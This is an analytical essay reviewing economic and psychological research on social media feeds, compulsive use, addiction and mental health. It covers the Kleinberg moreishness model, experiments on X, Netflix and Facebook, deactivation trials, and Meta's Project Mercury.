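Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a theory of why use and satisfaction diverge. They begin with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the guest had eaten salad instead, the host's conclusion would probably be right.

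Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. System 2 is reflective, and it decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for the time that system 1 is likely to waste. Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's benefit as the user's real benefit. Four numbers describe a visit:

- *p* is the probability, after any post, that system 1 wants another, in which case the user carries on without thinking. The paper calls this "moreishness".
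- *q* is the probability, after any post, that system 2 is still interested.
- *v* is the average value of a post to system 2 while it is interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time.

The user is interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average. After that, system 2 has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling until a post fails to hook system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average. Adding the two phases gives the length of the visit:

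expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each post in the first phase brings a net benefit of v − W. Each post in the second brings nothing and costs W. So

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If this is negative, system 2 chooses not to use the app at all. The table gives invented numbers for four feeds, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
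|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.900 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| More moreish | 0.900 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The more interesting feed and the more moreish one both raise use from 10 posts to 13. The more interesting feed increases the user's benefit by 30% and the more moreish one cuts it by 60%, but a company that only counts posts cannot tell which it has built. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, visits lengthen until they reach 15 posts, where the net benefit is zero. If the feed becomes any more moreish, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. This would explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

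People who can't stop eating crisps often enjoy them, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose v rises by 0.4 × p, so that more compulsive posts are also somewhat better. The user's benefit then peaks at 6, when p = 0.5, up from the original 5. A company that maximised use would raise p to about 0.9, where the user views between 18 and 19 posts and gains nothing.

Lee and Sundaram also model a reader who views too many posts, but Kleinberg and colleagues add the reader's decision to stay away and assume that the company wants to benefit its users. The harm in the Kleinberg model comes from treating behaviour as proof of preference, so a charity that ran a social network without adverts could do the same harm if it tuned its feed by session length.

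The model leaves out habits that build up over time. It also assumes that the reflective self is right, though people can be wrong, even after reflection, about what is good for them to read. The audit is consistent with the model but did not measure p or q. How many people have such a conflict is a question for field experiments on self-control.

### Whether to believe the answers

One objection to the audit is that people give flattering answers. Someone who says they don't want to see an angry tweet may be describing the reader they would like to be, or trying to please the researcher. Economists have long distrusted surveys for this reason, and because the answers often don't predict what people do.

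In the simulated timeline, participants kept attacks on their opponents and dropped attacks on their own side. This unflattering pattern gives some reason to doubt that they were just giving virtuous answers.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their general values, such as caring for others, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to each person. They calculated how well the two rankings of values agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The values in posts from accounts people followed agreed moderately with their own (0.30), but the values that X's ranking tended to promote from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for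 Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues also found that likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies were almost uncorrelated with those values, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to argue, and X weights predicted replies heavily, so its program may learn to show people more of what they argue with.

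This suggests that the contrast between revealed and stated preferences is too simple, because only some kinds of behaviour conflict with what people say they want. It also supports the old complaint about the points Facebook gave to comments. However, the evidence on replies is thin. The researchers recorded only 961 reactions, from 149 people, and 6.8% of those reactions (about 65) were replies. Reposts are also public, so people may use them to make themselves look good. Epstein and colleagues say that the feedback loop still needs a causal test.

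### What Netflix's viewing data can show

Personalisation can still make people better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, by Uğurel and Yabe (2026), cites a field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains over a standard bestseller list, though some gained much more than others.

Netflix has extensive data on the same question. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that 80% of Netflix's nearly 97 billion hours of viewing came from homepage recommendations. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), researchers from Netflix, Northwestern and Cornell tried to separate the value of a recommendation from the value of the programme itself. They built a statistical model of viewers' choices in which a recommendation can make a title more attractive,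 and checked it against an experiment that randomly altered recommendations.

Most of the extra viewing came from Netflix showing titles to people who were likely to want them. Prominent placement alone mattered less. The gains were largest for moderately popular titles, perhaps because viewers find the big hits anyway and very few people want the most obscure titles. This is evidence against the idea that a company can manipulate people into watching anything by putting it at the top of the screen.

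It says much less about whether viewers were better off. The outcome is engagement, and a model of this kind infers how much people value a programme from the fact that they chose it. A viewer who watched three more episodes and regretted it in the morning looks the same in the data as one who was delighted. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a well-targeted series could have raised q or p. (Five of the researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and a sixth had been a paid contractor.)

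Subscriptions provide a partial check, because members who get nothing from a service should eventually cancel. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* describes Netflix's program as using plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for long-term retention. But in the worked example, the user of the more moreish feed still gains 2 from each visit, so they keep coming back. Retention figures can show a company that its product leaves people worse off than having no product at all, but they are much less likely to show that the product delivers less than half the benefit it could.

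### Two experiments on X

Audits and viewing models cannot show how a feed affects people over time. Two later experiments changed what people saw on X for days or weeks without needing the company's permission.

Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment during the 2024 American presidential campaign, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained some political posts. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices. If a post showed at least four, the extension could move it. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week pushing these posts far down the feeds of one treatment group and inserting extra ones into the feeds of another. Each treatment group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their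 original order.

Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw less hostility were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. Both estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. Surveys inside the feed also found that anger changed by about five points out of 100, but this change had disappeared by the day after the experiment.

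It is uncertain whether the company would lose engagement with a cleaner feed. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though its estimates leaned towards less engagement. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said the final version, published in *Science* in 2025, linked problematic content with greater engagement.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own feed ranking. They paid 4,965 active American users to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the study, about three quarters used the ranked feed and the rest used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning ranking on as well as off.

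Turning on the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, people who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Turning ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither change significantly affected party loyalty, feelings towards the other party or satisfaction with life.

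The last of these results matters most for a claim of personal injury. People who turned on the ranked feed used X more than those who stayed with the chronological one, but the study detected no difference in their life satisfaction. Life satisfaction is a crude measure of the effect of changing one app, and seven weeks is short, so the study could easily have missed small benefits or harms.

### Why Facebook's experiment found no such effects

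The expert reaction from Science Media Centre Spain also said that the reranking experiment appeared to contradict the earlier null results on Meta's platforms. Most of this conflict is explained by differences in what each team changed.

Guess and colleagues replaced the whole feed, so the effects of less incivility and more untrustworthy political content may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues left most of the feed alone and removed about 91% of the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party. Their result shows that hostile posts can change how people feel about the other party, but not that switching to a chronological feed would.

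The Facebook experiment also tested only turning ranking off, and Gauthier and colleagues found no political effect from doing that on X either. They think this is because ranking changes whom people follow. Users who turned it on began following more conservative activists, and at the end of the experiment their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turn ranking off still follow the accounts it led them to. If this explanation is right, Facebook's chronological group may still have been seeing posts from a set of accounts that years of ranking had helped to shape.

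Another possible explanation is that the people who turned ranking on, having earlier chosen the chronological feed over X's default, are unusual in ways that affect how they respond to political posts. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, and the difference remained, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

The teams also measured different things. Opinions about a current prosecution or war are probably easier to change than feelings about a party. On feelings about parties, Gauthier and colleagues agree with the Facebook study. The content differed too, because X's program gave conservative posts extra prominence in 2023. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that findings about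 Twitter from four years earlier may no longer apply to X.

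## Experiments on self-control, habit and phone use

Kleinberg and colleagues' model supposes that people scroll for longer than they would choose on reflection. If so, some of them should want help to stop, and might even pay for a lock on an app that they could close themselves. Economists have tested this by offering people such a lock, and psychologists have looked for the features that make it hard to stop.

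### Present bias and habit

Present bias is the tendency to weigh immediate pleasures and discomforts more heavily than later ones. Suppose a woman decides in the afternoon how long to scroll in bed that night. The first half-hour will give her 5 units of enjoyment, and the next three will give her 4, 3 and 2. Each half-hour will also add 3.5 units of tiredness the next day. In the afternoon she weighs enjoyment and tiredness equally, so she plans to stop after an hour, for a net benefit of 2 units.

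At bedtime the enjoyment is immediate but the tiredness comes later, so she counts the tiredness at half its value, or 1.75 per half-hour. This is the same kind of discount as the β in Lee and Sundaram's model. All four half-hours now seem worth it, so she scrolls for two hours and her net benefit falls to zero. Someone who simply loved scrolling would have planned two hours from the start.

Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. This can be harmless, as when practising the guitar makes someone want to play more, but habit formation combined with present bias makes overuse grow. If weak self-control adds 20 minutes a day to someone's planned use, and each extra minute this week adds 0.4 of a minute next week, the excess rises to 28 minutes a day in the second week and 31 in the third, then levels off at about 33.

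Researchers can test for self-control problems and habit separately. People who know they have a self-control problem will want to restrict their future use. If use is habitual, a temporary cut will have effects that continue after the cause of the cut is gone.

### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for both effects in a field experiment between March and July 2020. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phones, and each participant installed an app that recorded screen time. The 1,933 Android users in the final sample spent an average of 333 minutes a day on their phones. The researchers studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as a group, which accounted for 153 of those minutes.

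At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and almost nobody wanted to use them more. The rest wanted to cut their use by an average of 34%.

The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants money to use the six apps less for three weeks, paying $2.50 for each hour saved, up to $150. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39% relative to the control group, which implies that more than a third of their usual time on the apps was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group. Three weeks later the gap was 12 minutes.

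This persistence suggests a habit, although Allcott and colleagues note that it could have other causes, such as online friendships that lapsed during the break. Participants predicted the lasting effect quite accurately. The researchers announced the payments three weeks ahead, and cutting down early would have made the money easier to earn, but participants did little to prepare. They cut down early by only about 12% of the amount the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

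In a separate random draw, the researchers gave 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and the tool closed an app once its time ran out. Some people could override the limit at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not override it. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% set limits that would have cut into their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the experiment. Average use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

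People's willingness to pay for a lock is strong evidence that many are not happy with their own phone use, because someone who was happy with it would have little reason to pay. But the surveys walked participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and simply offering the tool would probably have had a smaller effect. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone. Only 5% of the people surveyed at the start already used an app to limit their phone use, which is puzzling if demand is so widespread. Perhaps people don't know about these apps or find them too easy to evade, or perhaps the experiment exaggerated the demand.

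Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent totals. From this, the researchers estimate that people underestimate their own temptation by about a quarter. Most adults would therefore already know part of what they read on a warning label.

### How much use comes from weak self-control

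Allcott and colleagues combined the two treatments in a model to produce their best-known result, an estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps.

1. A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. If the response is proportional, each dollar an hour removes about 22 minutes.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. A charge of about $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect, so the researchers take $1.09 as the strength of temptation. They assume that the limits removed all of it.
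3. The slow fading of the payment's effect shows how strong the habit is. One extra minute a day in a three-week period adds 0.34 of a minute in the next period and 0.10 in the one after, and about 0.49 in total.
4. Those additional minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the long-run effect is larger:

24.3 × 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of the original 153 minutes. The experiment measured about half of this effect directly, and the other half is the model's estimate of the effect of habit. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over time and was 19 minutes a day in the final week, which counts against that estimate. The model predicted that it would grow as old habits faded, to roughly 33 minutes a day in the second three weeks. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost the motivation to keep to their limits, or that habits respond differently to limits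 and to payments.

Other evidence suggests that 31% could be too low. Many participants overrode their limits, so the limits probably did not remove all temptation, and most of the researchers' alternative estimates were higher. The 16% fall is the safer figure for what a practical tool achieved, while 31% is a reasonable estimate of something nobody can observe directly.

Individuals also vary widely around the average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the same researchers estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers warn that the experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos spread across most platforms. The participants were 34 years old on average, and none was under 18.

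The brief puts the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year across all American users. It also cites estimates that a single platform can give its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. People can therefore overuse a product and still gain from having it. But economists usually base such estimates on how much a person would have to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays, and this measure can be very inaccurate.

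### When users would rather everyone left

Someone with perfect self-control may still use an app they wish did not exist, because all their friends are on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) calls this a product market trap. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test for it in which more than 1,000 American college students put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Some of the offers were real, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

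| Average answer from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they would need if other participants at their university were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants there, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |

Over four weeks, the average TikTok user is $24 worse off when everybody on campus has the app than when nobody does. A user who then leaves alone loses a further $55, ending up $79 worse off than on a campus without TikTok. The ordinary measure of TikTok's value to a user is that $55, which is misleading because it shows only that being on the app is better than being the one person who is not. People who never used the apps also disliked having them on campus, and including them raises the average payment for removing TikTok to $43.

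Among users who kept using an app they wanted gone, the most common main reason was fear of missing out (76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok). For comparison, only 5% of students would have preferred a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

The averages make the result look clearer than it is. Fewer than half of Instagram users (46%) put a negative value on having the app on campus. For TikTok the figure was 60%, but only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some people may like the idea of leaving an app for four weeks along with their whole campus, but not want to abolish it. The experiment also covered only students, who spend much of their time among people who use the same apps.

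A collective trap differs from addictive design. A dull network with no autoplay and no ranking could trap people if everyone they knew had joined. The experiment is good evidence against inferring that people benefit from an app because they use it, but it doesn't show that companies exploit weak self-control. It is also a reason for caution about experiments in which people leave one at a time. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps more when TikTok disappeared for everyone than when they gave it up alone.

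### Feeds and slot machines

Critics often say that feeds hook people the way slot machines do. The comparison goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied animals in boxes where pressing a lever could deliver food. On a variable-ratio schedule, the food comes after an unpredictable number of presses, perhaps 3 the first time and 17 the next. Animals on this schedule press quickly and keep pressing long after the food stops. Slot machines pay out in a similar way, and a person who refreshes a feed may likewise find something wonderful, twenty new likes, or nothing.

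Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested part of this comparison on more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half of them used Instagram, and the rest used forums about fashion or gardening. In the researchers' model, people choose how long to wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting delays the next batch of likes, and they lose more by waiting when likes are plentiful. People should therefore post faster after a run of popular posts, as rats press a lever faster when food is plentiful.

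On Instagram, the gaps between posts were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a user's recent rewards had been high. The learning model described about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady average rate. But an exciting holiday might produce both more posts and more likes, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes on an imitation social network for 25 minutes. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce.

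This is good evidence that likes encourage people to post, but it does not test the effect of unpredictable rewards like those of a slot machine. The researchers changed the average number of likes but kept their unpredictability the same, with an equally wide range in both halves of the experiment. People might simply have been responding to larger rewards, as a waiter might work faster for bigger tips. The experiment also concerned posting, whereas most complaints are about scrolling. Lindström and colleagues say that their data cannot settle whether intense use is addictive.

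Routine may drive the heaviest users' posting more than new likes do. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) applied similar models to 2,696 Twitter users and found that a mixture of reward learning and habit fitted best. Habit here means continuing to post at one's recent pace regardless of likes, and more frequent posters showed more of it. Likes may have built the habit, but a journalist who tweets for work every morning would look just as habitual in the data.

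Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, made a more direct comparison with addiction. One leading theory holds that addicts come to want a drug more while enjoying it the same amount or less. To measure wanting, the researchers had 95 young adults repeatedly choose whether to exert effort for time on TikTok or, in another session, on Netflix. The participants enjoyed TikTok less than Netflix, but they did not show the stronger wanting that the theory associates with addiction. They were about equally willing to work for either, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

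The second experiment involved 235 TikTok users, about half of whom said they felt addicted to the app. The researchers offered them either normal TikTok or a silent, greyscale version. An addict should keep working for a reward even after it gets worse, but those who felt addicted persisted no more than the others. The two groups also did not clearly differ in their willingness to work for TikTok.

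This conclusion is complicated by the fact that participants overall worked as hard for grey, silent TikTok as for the normal version, despite enjoying the grey version far less. Perhaps many people pursue the app out of habit, whether or not they feel addicted. Or the effort task may be too crude to detect changes in how much people want an app, which would also weaken the other null results. Netflix is also an imperfect comparison, because it has an allegedly addictive feature too.

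### What turning off autoplay does

*An Experimental Study of Netflix Use* is unusual in testing only one of these features, autoplay. According to the UChicago News article *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay*, a team led by Brennan Schaffner studied 76 moderate or heavy Netflix viewers. Half turned autoplay off and half left it on. The researchers compared each group's viewing with its viewing over the previous six months.

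*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) found that turning autoplay off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and made each session 17 minutes shorter. The gap between episodes grew by about 24 seconds, but the time between sessions did not change. This suggests that autoplay works by removing a moment in which viewers might decide to stop. The study had only 76 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and light viewers might respond less.

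The idea that a pause helps fits the theory of present bias. If temptation fades within minutes, a short wait lets people decide almost as they would have in advance. Allcott and colleagues therefore made some participants wait before overriding a limit. The limits built into Apple and Google phones mostly let people override them immediately.

Ranking has stronger causal evidence than autoplay, because people in the large 2020 experiment spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram without ranking. The direct evidence on likes covers only posting. The usual case against infinite scroll is that it removes a stopping point, as autoplay does, and so should prolong use in the same way. The analogy is plausible, though reaching the bottom of a page interrupts people less than reaching the end of an episode. The claim that unpredictable posts and notifications work like a slot machine's payouts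 also rests on analogy. Notifications and streaks mainly prompt people to start a new visit, so the Netflix result provides little evidence about their effects.

In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues propose a useful test for telling addictive features from ones that simply make a product better. A feature is addictive, rather than merely engaging, if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. The fall in viewing without autoplay is therefore not enough on its own to show that autoplay is addictive, because some viewers may be glad to have the next episode start automatically.

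### What counts as addiction

Economists, clinicians and ordinary users mean different things by "addiction". For Allcott and colleagues it is habit formation combined with a self-control problem, which can be mild. Clinicians look for a cluster of symptoms that disrupts someone's life. The psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed six, which *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* applies to social media:

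- salience, when the activity dominates a person's thoughts
- mood modification, when the person uses it to change how they feel
- tolerance, when they need more of it for the same effect
- withdrawal, when they feel bad without it
- conflict, when it damages relationships, work or study
- relapse, when attempts to cut down fail

Social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis in either main manual, the American DSM-5 or the World Health Organization's ICD-11. The DSM-5 does recognise gambling disorder as an addiction. *Beyond time spent online* recounts that in 2013 the DSM-5 also placed internet gaming disorder in Section III, for conditions that need more research. The World Health Organization has listed gaming disorder as a medical condition since 2018. A behaviour can therefore qualify as an addiction without involving a drug. The omission of social media addiction reflects unsettled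 evidence and does not prove that nobody has such a disorder.

Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports that Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed a roughly representative sample of 380 American adults who use Instagram. 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood conclude that most heavy use is a habit.

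They think news coverage may encourage the mistake. Over three years, they counted 4,383 American news articles containing the phrase "social media addiction" and only 50 containing "social media habit". The comparison is a little unfair, since few people would say "social media habit" even when describing one. They also ran a more informative experiment with another 824 users. Participants prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and Instagram more. The label may therefore make it harder for people to cut down.

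The 2% figure is imprecise because it represents only about eight people, and sampling error alone would allow a true figure of roughly 1% to 4%. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María notes that the participants averaged 44 years old and calls for repeating the study with people aged 12 to 30.

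Estimates from younger groups are much higher. *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction* reports that 18.3% of 720 Indian students passed the cut-off on the Bergen scale, a common questionnaire based on the six symptoms. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* cites an overall figure of about 24% of users. Looser criteria give even higher figures. In the 2020 phone experiment, 41% of participants often or always had at least one sign of severe addiction, and 84% had at least one moderate sign, such as checking their phone as soon as they woke up, though a single moderate sign is weak evidence of addiction.

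These questionnaires probably measure something real, such as distress or a feeling of lost control, but Gunschera and colleagues found no relation between Bergen scale scores and their three markers of addiction. Esther Rincón, a psychologist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says clinics do see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. She adds that patients rarely come in complaining of an Instagram addiction, and usually have another condition, such as anxiety or depression, alongside their heavy use.

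The 2% and the 31% are therefore compatible. The first is the share of Instagram users who may have a disorder, and the second is the share of time on six apps that people would rather not have spent. Most of the people whose use makes up the 31% have lost only some time. The children in Rincón's clinics would have a stronger legal claim, but these experiments provide the least evidence about them.

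## Facebook's spread through colleges and the dispute over mental health

The phone experiments measured lost time, not damage to health. Heavy users of social media report worse mental health than light users, but unhappiness may lead to heavy use rather than result from it. Something else can also cause both, such as a break-up that leaves someone unhappy and with more free time. The way Facebook first spread through colleges helps to separate these explanations.

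### One college at a time

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted American colleges in batches, partly because it had few servers and partly to seem exclusive. Students could join only with an email address from an admitted college. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used mostly archived copies of Facebook's front page to work out when it reached 775 colleges, then matched the dates to a national survey of students' health.

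Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose college A gets Facebook in autumn 2004 and college B gets it a year later. Between the spring surveys of 2004 and 2005, the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 29% at A and from 22% to 24% at B. Nobody at B had Facebook in either survey, so B's rise of 2 points reflects whatever else was happening to students that year. Subtracting it from A's rise of 4 points leaves 2 points for Facebook. (These numbers are invented. The real analysis pooled about 360,000 responses from 17 rounds of the survey.)

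Facebook reached selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. That difference doesn't undermine the method, but a faster decline in those students' mental health would. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign of one in the semesters before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college in the same survey, some of whom had had access to Facebook for longer because they started college earlier. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health, which differences between colleges cannot explain.

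Facebook's arrival worsened students' scores on an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.15. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile of poor mental health to about the 53rd. The researchers calculate that this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

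The answers were self-reported, so Facebook might only have made students more willing to admit to depression. If so, they should also have skipped fewer sensitive questions and reported more of other stigmatised experiences. They did neither. Use of therapy, antidepressants and other depression services also rose among the fifth of students most at risk because of characteristics such as age and sex.

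Braghieri and colleagues also estimate that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. This estimate is much less certain, because it assumes that neither Facebook's effects nor students' use of it changed after 2005.

### Comparing oneself with classmates

The researchers favour the explanation that Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with their classmates. People post the flattering parts of their lives, and a reader who forgets this will conclude that nearly everyone else is having more fun. If students allowed for this, about half of them should find that they are doing better than most.

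Two findings support this account. The harm was greater for students who might have felt left out because they lived off campus or had credit card debt. Students also came to believe that their classmates drank more, although the researchers found no effect on how much students drank. Beliefs about other drugs did not change, which fits what students were posting at the time. This evidence is indirect, because students who live off campus differ from others in many ways and the survey did not ask who used Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues found no significant evidence for the main rival explanation, that excessive internet use was disrupting students' lives.

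Facebook in those years had profiles and lists of friends, but, as *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, it lacked the content feed and general photo sharing it has now. Without a feed, there was nothing for an algorithm to rank, yet the average user in early 2006 logged in six times a day.

Today's products could have a larger or smaller effect than early Facebook did. A modern feed holds people's attention for longer and shows them more polished lives, but many of those lives belong to strangers, and seeing classmates at a party may hurt more than seeing a celebrity on holiday. Users may also have learned to discount what they see.

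### Paying people to leave

A deactivation experiment pays a random group of users to close their accounts for a while and compares them with users who stay. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and two colleagues ran an influential one before the 2018 American midterm elections and published it in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. Their main sample was people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for a month for $102. Leaving Facebook reduced self-reported feelings of depression by 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.07 increase in severe depression in the college study.

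In a later, much larger trial before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, 2025). A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups would feel they were in a study about quitting. Meta ran the accounts and some of its employees were co-authors, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

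The researchers asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks, and combined the answers into an index. The index improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The Facebook result is statistically robust. The Instagram result is significant on its own but not after a correction for the trial's 61 main outcomes, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out. Most of those outcomes were political, so the correction may be too strict for readers interested only in mood.

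An improvement of 0.060 would move the median user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. In the original answers, the average change across both platforms was equivalent to 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often" and nobody else changing. Typical psychological treatments, such as mindfulness training, have an effect more than four times as large.

These averages are weak evidence about any particular person. An average improvement of 0.060 standard deviations could mean that leaving Facebook improved everybody's mood slightly, or that it improved the mood of six people in a hundred by a full standard deviation and did nothing for the other 94. A claim for personal injury would be far stronger in the second case.

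The trial also mostly compared using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps. People who left Instagram spent as long on their phones as before, and people who left Facebook moved about three quarters of the freed time to other apps. If TikTok is as bad for someone's mood as Instagram, swapping one for the other would show no benefit. The trial therefore measures the effects specific to each platform better than it measures the effect of social media as a whole.

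### Project Mercury

Meta also ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. Lawyers for American school districts disclosed it in November 2025 in a court filing, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that, according to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others.

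The filing alleges that Meta then cancelled further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that staying silent would be like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to Fast Company, he said the study had failed to overcome expectation effects. People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and report that they do.

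This scientific objection is reasonable and applies to every deactivation experiment, because participants know when they have left Facebook. Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem, but did not remove it, by paying the comparison group to leave for a week. The college study is less vulnerable, because students in 2004 did not know they were part of an experiment and had heard few warnings about social media. Its results point in the same direction as Mercury's, as do those of both published deactivation trials. Meta's objection is therefore a better reason to doubt the size of Mercury's effects than their existence.

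It is also a weak reason for keeping quiet, since the company could have published the result with that caveat. But Meta helped to run a bigger and better study that same year, under terms that gave it no veto, so it does not appear to have had a blanket policy of hiding the truth. According to the filing, Meta also told Congress that it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury's reported results do not flatly contradict this, because they concern Facebook users in general rather than teenage girls in particular. A failure-to-warn claim depends mainly on what Meta should have told people about a finding that it considered unreliable but some of its own researchers considered sound.

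### The dispute over teenagers

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported an episode of major depression rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, and younger adolescents' mental health also worsened. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame smartphones and social media for much of this. Other psychologists, Candice Odgers, Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski and Christopher Ferguson, have argued that the evidence is too weak or the effects too small to support that conclusion.

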